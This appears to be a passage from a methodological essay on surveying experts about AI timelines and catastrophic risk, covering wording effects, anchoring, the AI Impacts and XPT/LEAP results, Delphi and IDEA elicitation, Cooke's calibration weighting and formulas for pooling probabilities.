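METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to put conditional questions to eight experts and ten superforecasters in a pilot survey. One question was how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. A condition like this separates disagreement about whether the capability will arrive from disagreement about what would follow, but it also makes the answer easy to misquote. Suppose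 an expert sees a 20 percent chance that AI will match the researchers, and a 40 percent chance of the speed-up if it does. If the speed-up can't happen any other way, its overall probability is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. A headline that gave 40 percent without the condition would overstate that probability by a factor of five.

### Anchoring

Even an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched the spin of a wheel numbered from 0 to 100. They first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

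Expertise doesn't remove anchoring either. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents tour a house and estimate its value, and varied the asking price in the information pack. The agents' estimates moved by about 41 percent of the difference in asking price. In *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, Campbell and Sharpe (2009) found that professional forecasts of monthly US economic data were systematically too close to the figures for recent months. Unlike the number on the wheel, an asking price and last month's figure carry some information, but the economists gave last month's figure too much weight. An example in the instructions or a well-known forecast could anchor answers to a question about AI in the same way.

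Very small probabilities seem the most sensitive to wording. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by a factor of almost a million. The people who gave the much lower estimates had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had answered in the form "1 in X".

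Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) that this undermines researchers' answers of 5 percent. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001 percent and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, though they had had more time to come across other examples of small risks. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation but a weaker one against anchoring, because a scale from 0 to 100 may suggest an answer of a few percent, just as the lightning example may suggest a tiny one. Nobody knows which format gives the more accurate answer.

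### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times with nearly identical questions, and it randomly varies the wording within each survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the 2016 results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The response figures for 2022 come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. According to Grace, the group ran a fourth survey in 2024, but it had not released the results by October 2025.

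| Survey | Researchers contacted | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 18,459 with working addresses | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2016 and 2022, the researchers surveyed had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added four more publication venues. Authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample. Respondents in 2023 could receive $50.

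The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong opinions about AI risk would not determine who took part. Müller and Bostrom had been more open in their survey for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They wrote in their letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so recipients could tell what interested the researchers before reading the questions.

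For questions about timing, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one of two wordings. Half gave the number of years until an event would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (10, 20 and 40 for the question about all tasks). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the 2023 answers before any curve-fitting.

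| Question | All tasks: median (mean) | All occupations: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (41) | 40 (508,000) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (1,310) | 70 (784,000) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (457,000) | 100 (1,010,000) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (18.3%) | 0% (6.0%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (34.7%) | 2% (12.3%) |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% (54.6%) | Not asked |
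| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% (24.7%) |

The huge means come from a few people who answered "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. The mean can reach 784,000 years even if fewer than one respondent in a hundred answers "never", so only the medians are useful for the questions about dates.

On the question about all tasks, the median respondent who was asked for dates put a 50 percent chance 20 years away. The median respondent who was asked for probabilities gave only 30 percent at 20 years and reached 50 percent at 40 years. To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50 percent at 17 years when respondents gave dates and at 34 years when they gave probabilities. The published year of 2047 is a compromise between these results, which correspond to roughly 2040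 and 2057. The difference between the two wordings is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger still, with occupations coming 69 years later in the 2023 survey, 104 in 2022 and 75 in 2016. The forecast for occupations should be the same or earlier, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation.

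Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included AI Impacts' instruction to assume that science continues without disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had also forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This last step probably matters a good deal, because it makes people think of the hardest case just before they answer. AI Impacts could test this by giving the same preliminary questions to a random half of the people who answer about tasks.

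Articles that cite the 2023 survey rarely give both its forecast for tasks and its forecast for occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 such articles and found seven that gave either forecast. Six gave only the one for tasks, and one gave both.

### The extinction questions

Almost every respondent in 2023 also answered two questions about the probability of something like human extinction. In one, AI Impacts told them to assume that machines able to do every task will exist, and to divide 100 points among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

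| Question | Answers in 2023 | Mean | Median | Mean and median in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 14%, 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 15.7%, 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 20.5%, 10% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | Not asked |

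Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high in both years. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

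The mean for "extremely bad" was only 9 percent, although the category should cover at least as much as extinction and permanent disempowerment, and respondents were asked to assume that very capable AI exists, which should if anything raise the number. One plausible reason for the low mean is that respondents had to split 100 points between this outcome and four others. Some people may also consider disempowerment less than extremely bad.

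Grace points out that the medians were all 5 or 10 percent, and that researchers who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that the typical respondent doesn't dismiss the risk when asked about it directly. It isn't strong evidence for 5 percent over 3 or 8, because people favour round numbers, and a median can stay on a popular one while many answers around it change. Nor does it show that extinction is researchers' main worry. When another survey asked AI researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risks.

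### Is there a stable belief to report?

The wording of the questions appears to affect the answers more than it would if each researcher had a settled set of probabilities in mind. Many respondents have probably never considered when machines will be able to do every occupation, and they construct an answer on the spot. AI Impacts estimated that the 2022 questionnaire took a median of about 15 minutes, and its introduction called for "current best guesses".

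Each wording produces its own consistent answers. The extinction questions that AI Impacts repeated gave nearly identical results in 2022 and 2023, and in all three surveys, asking respondents for probabilities led to later forecasts than asking them for dates. This consistency doesn't show that the answers are valid, but it makes changes over time more trustworthy than levels, provided that the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts moved earlier for both tasks and occupations.

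Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here, but prefers to combine all the wordings because readers will remember a single number anyway. The combined forecast gives a 20 percent chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. But 2073 lies between two groups of answers that contradict each other, and it would change if AI Impacts gave one wording more weight. It is better to publish the result for each wording next to the combined one.

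All these comparisons are between random groups, so they can't show how often an individual would contradict themselves. Measuring that requires asking the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted earlier respondents, apparently for the first time in AI forecasting. But three years had passed, so a changed answer may simply mean that the person had learned something. A second interview after a week or two would test stability better.

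### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used for their panel on AI risk, gives experts time to think before they revise their answers. The RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s to pool expert opinion without letting the most senior or most talkative person dominate. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and they answer privately, usually with reasons. The facilitator then sends back a summary, such as the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the arguments with names removed. Experts can then revise their answers, and those who stay far from the rest may have to explain why. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or the panel has completed a fixed number of rounds. The group's answer is typically the median of the last round.

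IDEA, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, is a modified Delphi that adds direct conversation. Murray and colleagues use it to set the values in their models of AI risk. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) give instructions in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and the evidence alone. For a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Starting with the extremes keeps the best guess from acting as an anchor for them.
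2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare evidence and find out whether they have read the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second and final set of numbers.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the final numbers mathematically, often with a simple mean.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the facilitator must first put the ranges on a common scale. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20, with 60 percent confidence in a range from 10 to 30. To convert this to an 80 percent range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range from about 7 to 33.

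### Does discussion make the answers better?

Discussion and feedback often bring answers closer together. Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes an early Delphi exercise in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360, but nobody has been able to check which were closer to the true number.

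Narrowing the spread of answers can make individual experts more accurate without improving the group's answer. If every expert adopts the mean of the first round, the typical expert gets closer to the truth, because the mean is usually more accurate than a typical individual, but the mean stays the same. A fair test therefore has to compare the group's answer before and after the narrowing.

The formula for the error of a panel's mean shows how discussion could make the mean less accurate. Suppose ten experts each have a typical error of 20 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error of their mean is 12.2 points. If discussion reduces each person's typical error to 17 points but raises the correlation to 0.6, because everyone has now heard the same arguments, the standard error rises to 13.6 points. The spread of the answers meanwhile shrinks from about 17 points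 to 11, so the panel looks more certain even though its mean is less accurate. Discussion would have to reduce individual errors to about 15 points to make the mean more accurate in this example.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students estimate facts over several rounds. When the students could see one another's answers, the range of estimates shrank but the group's error did not. The students exchanged only numbers, so they could not learn why their estimates differed.

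Estimates are better when people exchange reasons. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues had 5,180 people answer general-knowledge questions alone and then agree on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming and colleagues had 76 participants in eight groups predict 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, and later compared the predictions with what happened. Both individual and group judgments improved in the second round, partly because discussion had cleared up ambiguous wording.

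Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments with Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi beat a simple average of independent answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Rowe and Wright complain that many of those studies used students and questions whose answers could be found in an almanac.

On the whole, the evidence favours discussion when panel members have different relevant knowledge or have understood the question differently. A museum registrar who explains what an inspection involves can correct an error shared by every AI researcher on the panel. Discussion is much less clearly useful for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, where few facts could settle the matter, and it may not even narrow the disagreement. In the tournament behind *Forecasting Existential Risks*, superforecasters and experts debated for months, and at the end the median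 probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still 0.38 percent among the superforecasters and 3 percent among the AI experts. Private first answers take almost no effort to keep, so researchers should collect them before any discussion and publish them with the final ones.

### A pilot test for wording effects

A short pilot can reveal a wording effect before the main survey. Suppose a team wants to know when AI will be able to do all the work of an exhibit clerk. It first has five people think aloud while answering, as AI Impacts did with its new questions, and rewrites anything they misunderstand. It then recruits 80 people like the future respondents. Half, chosen at random, name the year by which there is a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do the job, and the other half give the chance that it will be able to by 2066.

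The team can compare the groups by counting the people in each who put the chance at 50 percent or more by 2066. In the group that gives dates, these are the people who name 2066 or an earlier year. If they number 32 of the 40 people in that group and 20 of the 40 in the other, the shares are 80 and 50 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the true gap probably lies between 10 and 50 points. An effect of this size would not be surprising given the AI Impacts results. With only ten people per group, the standard error would be about 20 points, and the same 30-point gap could easily be chance.

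A week after two groups answer differently worded versions of a question, everyone answers again, half of each group with the same wording and half with the other. Suppose 4 of the 40 people who get the same wording cross the 50 percent line, compared with 14 of the 40 who get the other wording. The 4 show ordinary inconsistency, so the change in wording caused most of the movement among the people who got the other version. The team should then use both wordings in the main survey, assign them at random and report the results separately.

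A ten-member panel that labels tasks can run a similar test on itself. Each member labels the same 30 tasks, 15 under each wording, and half the members get the wordings the other way round. A severe rater then lowers the scores for both wordings by about the same amount, so the team can't mistake severity for an effect of the wording.

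## Testing experts' calibration and combining their answers

Experts on a panel can understand a question and still misjudge how much they know. Researchers can check for this by asking calibration questions, which the researchers know the answers to but the experts don't. Experts are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70 percent of the things they call 70 percent likely come true.

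For yes-or-no events, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a museum registrar gives three loans a 70, 20 and 90 percent chance of arriving late, and only the first is late. The scores are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, which average 0.31. Someone who knows nothing and says 50 percent every time would average 0.25, so the one confident mistake makes the registrar's average worse than that.

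Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If three loans in ten arrive late, a registrar who says 30 percent for every loan is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague says 60 percent for five of the loans and 0 percent for the other five. If all three late loans are among the first five, the colleague is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.12, because the colleague can partly tell which loans will be late, and the Brier score depends on that as well as on calibration.

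### Cooke's classical model

Estimates of AI's impact often need quantities, such as the hours a program would save. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to test experts on quantities, and to weight them by the results, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Cooke's classical model has five steps:

1. **Ask calibration questions.** Each expert answers about ten questions from the panel's own field. For each, they give a value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 95 percent chance. The outer two values form a 90 percent interval.
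2. **Count where the true values fall.** The three values divide the scale into four parts. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 5 percent of true values should fall in the lowest part, 45 percent in each of the middle parts and 5 percent in the highest.
3. **Compute a calibration score.** This is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A high score is good.
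4. **Compute an information score.** This measures how narrow the expert's intervals are, compared with an even spread over a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers. Narrower intervals score higher.
5. **Set the weights.** An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The model then averages the experts' probability distributions using these performance weights.

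The calibration score compares the observed shares *s* with the expected shares *p*. The model adds up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four parts, multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions, and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose that 4 of an expert's 10 answers fall outside the 90 percent intervals, two on each side, and that the other six fall evenly on either side of the middle values. The observed shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The sum is

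2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.311

Multiplying by 20 gives 6.2, for a calibration score of about 0.10. If the expert answered 20 questions with the same proportions, the result would be 12.4 and the score about 0.006. A score of 0.006 is strong evidence of overconfidence, but a score of 0.10 isn't, because about one in ten perfectly calibrated experts would do as badly.

A ten-question test can also make a poorly calibrated expert look good. An expert whose 90 percent intervals contain the truth only 60 percent of the time has a one in six chance of missing at most two of the ten answers. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 26 percent chance of missing at least two. Two misses could easily come from either expert, so short tests can't reliably distinguish well-calibrated experts from poorly calibrated ones.

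The length of the test also strongly affects the weights. Suppose the true value falls outside expert A's range 40 percent of the time and outside expert B's 20 percent of the time, equally often above and below. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, A typically answers 400, 500 and 600, which gives an information score of 1.15. B typically gives a wider range, with answers of 250, 500 and 750, and scores only 0.37.

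| | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A's calibration score | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| B's calibration score | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| A's share of the total weight | 28% | 3% |

After ten questions, A still has more than a quarter of the weight because A's intervals are narrow. After twenty, A has almost none, and a cutoff of 0.05 would remove A.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Weights nearly always look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair comparison has to test them on other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reanalysed 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. They set the weights using 80 percent of each study's calibration questions and scored the combined answers on the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods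 were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) had found a much smaller advantage for performance weights. Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 earlier studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises the expert's weight, and the test then scores the panel on that question. The objection is sound, so Clemen's result is weak evidence against the method.

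The dispute is also about how to score the combinations. Colson and Cooke multiplied calibration by information, the same way the model sets its weights. Performance weights scored only about 75 percent as high as equal weights on calibration but about twice as high on information, so they scored higher overall. They suit a team that needs a narrow range and can tolerate some loss of calibration. The case for them is weaker when estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, where an overconfident answer could be very harmful.

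*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2021) gives better evidence that some experts really are more accurate than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences in performance, the real experts would have differed from one another about as much as the shuffled ones, but they differed far more.

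A long test can put such differences to use. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between AI forecasting programs and professional forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers the previous round, the organisers choose the best programs by their performance on questions that the professionals don't answer, so the top ten aren't merely the programs that got lucky on the questions used for the comparison. But an open contest probably attracts many poor programs, so selecting the best should help less on a panel of invited experts.

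### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Some AI forecasters now have enough of a track record to be tested. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced the extinction estimates in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, some in AI and others in fields such as nuclear war and pandemics.

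Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams from their own group, and then in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters. In the last stage, they saw another team's forecasts and arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

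At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, compared with 2.1 percent for the median superforecaster. The ratio was larger for extinction, at about eight to one.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers had become known. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so.

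| What happened | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
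| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These results appear to favor the AI experts, but how strongly depends on how independent the four outcomes are. If they were fully independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. But all four resulted from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. If they would either all have happened or all have failed to happen, the ratio is only between 2 and 4.

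Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the groups didn't underestimate technology in general, and a correction that speeds up every forecast would have made their climate answers worse.

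### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now tests forecasts about AI more regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025 and asks new questions in roughly monthly waves. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff of policy think tanks.

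In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to the uncertainty that individual experts express. Researchers who kept only each person's best guess would lose the variation that comes from individual uncertainty.

The outcomes of several forecasts are now fully or partly known. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares these forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd is on the panel, and two rows of the table below show Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most other members'. The forecasts of software task length come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted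 by 2030* reports the forecast on mathematics by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
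| Longest software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% (experts) | AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof |

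Almost every row shows an underestimate, partly because of when the comparison was made. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by July, but nobody can show it was too high until the year ends, so any tally made before the deadline overstates the share of underestimates. The figure for work tasks doesn't have this problem, and its error is fairly small. The errors on the two benchmarks are so large that the timing hardly matters.

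Forecasters did especially badly on mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, Todd reports, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one that year. A single event with a 5 percent forecast proves little, since such events should happen one time in twenty. Forecasters' repeated misses in the same direction on related questions are stronger evidence of poor calibration.

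People who are enthusiastic about AI sometimes make this error too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They expected the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share.

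Some people have predicted too much progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and later put the figure at 75 percent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate again, to between 70 and 90 percent.

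AI researchers have not always been too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey's 32 milestones in 2023, and its broadest summary of the researchers' forecasts was "just right." The recent underestimates mostly concern what AI can do and how much money AI companies make. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Errors on the benchmark questions are therefore not enough reason to adjust an estimate of AI's impact on jobs.

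Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their expectations of how important AI will be by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did. Their median forecast for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks is now 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Superforecasters were more cautious than experts in the XPT, but that pattern no longer holds on these questions.

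### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

Using people's records on short-term forecasts to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe would be reasonable if the same skill produced accurate answers to both kinds of question. Evidence for this could come from finding that people's accuracy over one or two years predicted their accuracy over ten or twenty, preferably on questions about new technology.

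In the XPT, the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates was close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

A weak link between forecasters' accuracy and their views of the risk could still exist, because a few dozen questions measure a person's accuracy poorly. If the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from zero in a sample of 169 people. But even a strong correlation would only show that accurate forecasters tend to agree about the risk, and they could all be wrong.

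One objection to relying on superforecasters, raised in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, is that they earned the title by predicting near-term political events, a skill that may not carry over to a new technology. Subject experts' skill may not carry over either. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders.

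Short-run results bear on one part of the risk, the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and 2 percent if it is slow. Someone who accepts both figures, sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress and ignores the cases in between should put the risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. If the recent surprises raise their estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent, their estimate of the risk rises to 6 percent. Short-run results don't test the 10 and 2 percent figures, which depend on whether people can control very capable systems and how governments respond.

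Nobody can score those figures yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and AI experts 9 percent. Questions like that will help show whether accuracy lasts over eight years, but most forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 are so low that they will score almost the same if no catastrophe occurs.

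Even if humanity survives to 2100, that would be little evidence for the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction over the experts' 3 percent. A hundred unrelated risks of the same size would be much more informative, because the chance that none of them happened would be 68 percent at 0.38 percent each and only 5 percent at 3 percent each. Researchers can test how well people handle small probabilities by asking them to forecast many unlikely events that resolve within a year or two. This would test their forecasts of ordinary unlikely events, not of extinction, but it would at least identify people who say 1 percent when they should say 0.01 percent.

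### Combining probabilities

Most AI panels have no test scores for weighting their experts, so researchers weight everyone equally and choose a formula, such as the mean or median, to combine numerical estimates (yes-or-no labels need other methods). If five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 2, 10 and 50 percent, the mean is 12.6 percent but the median is 2 percent.

Another option is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10 percent probability gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The five odds are 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives 0.0297, which converts to a probability of 2.9 percent.

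The formulas respond very differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 20.6% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 12.6% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Middle answer rises from 2% to 5% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |

If exactly one of the experts has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that person, the chance of the event is the mean. The mean also preserves a serious warning that most of the experts disagree with. But the expert who said 50 percent contributes 10 of the 12.6 points, so anyone who uses the mean should find out why that person said it. Ranjan and Gneiting also proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that averaging different forecasts that are each well calibrated gives a badly calibrated result. The average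 is too cautious, which for an unlikely event usually means too high.

The median protects against typing errors and people who misread the question, and it describes the typical expert's answer well. In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, although this shows that combining answers helps more than it shows that the median is the best way to combine them. The median also ignores how far away the other answers are. If the two highest were 3 and 4 percent instead of 10 and 50, the median would still be 2 percent.

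The geometric mean of odds takes account of every answer and gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the answers are combined. If all five experts learn something that doubles the odds, the result is 5.6 percent in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 18.2 percent if the experts update before their answers are combined and 22.4 percent if the update comes afterward. (The median gives 3.9 percent either way.) However, the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to tiny answers. A single expert who enters 0 percent brings the whole panel's estimate to 0, and few people can say whether they mean 0.1 or 0.001 percent.

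Some forecasting teams also move the combined probability further from 50 percent. In *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme* (2014), Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain that each forecaster has only part of the available information and so stays too close to 50 percent. Pooling the information should produce a more confident answer. For instance, raising odds of 0.0297 to the power of 1.5 lowers the estimate from 2.9 to 0.5 percent. The evidence for this adjustment comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolved within months. Using it to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe is much riskier, because the experts may all have read the same arguments and there are no past outcomes to help choose the power.

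When five answers are this far apart, a team should publish all of them along with the combined answer. The median is the natural choice for reporting what a typical expert believes. The mean is easier to defend for a decision in which the size of the harm doesn't depend on which expert is right, provided that the experts with the highest answers can give reasons for them.

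## Extending expert labels with a statistical model

A panel seldom has time to label every item, so researchers often have people label some items and then fit a statistical model to predict labels for the rest. The model uses features known for every item, such as how much originality a job requires.

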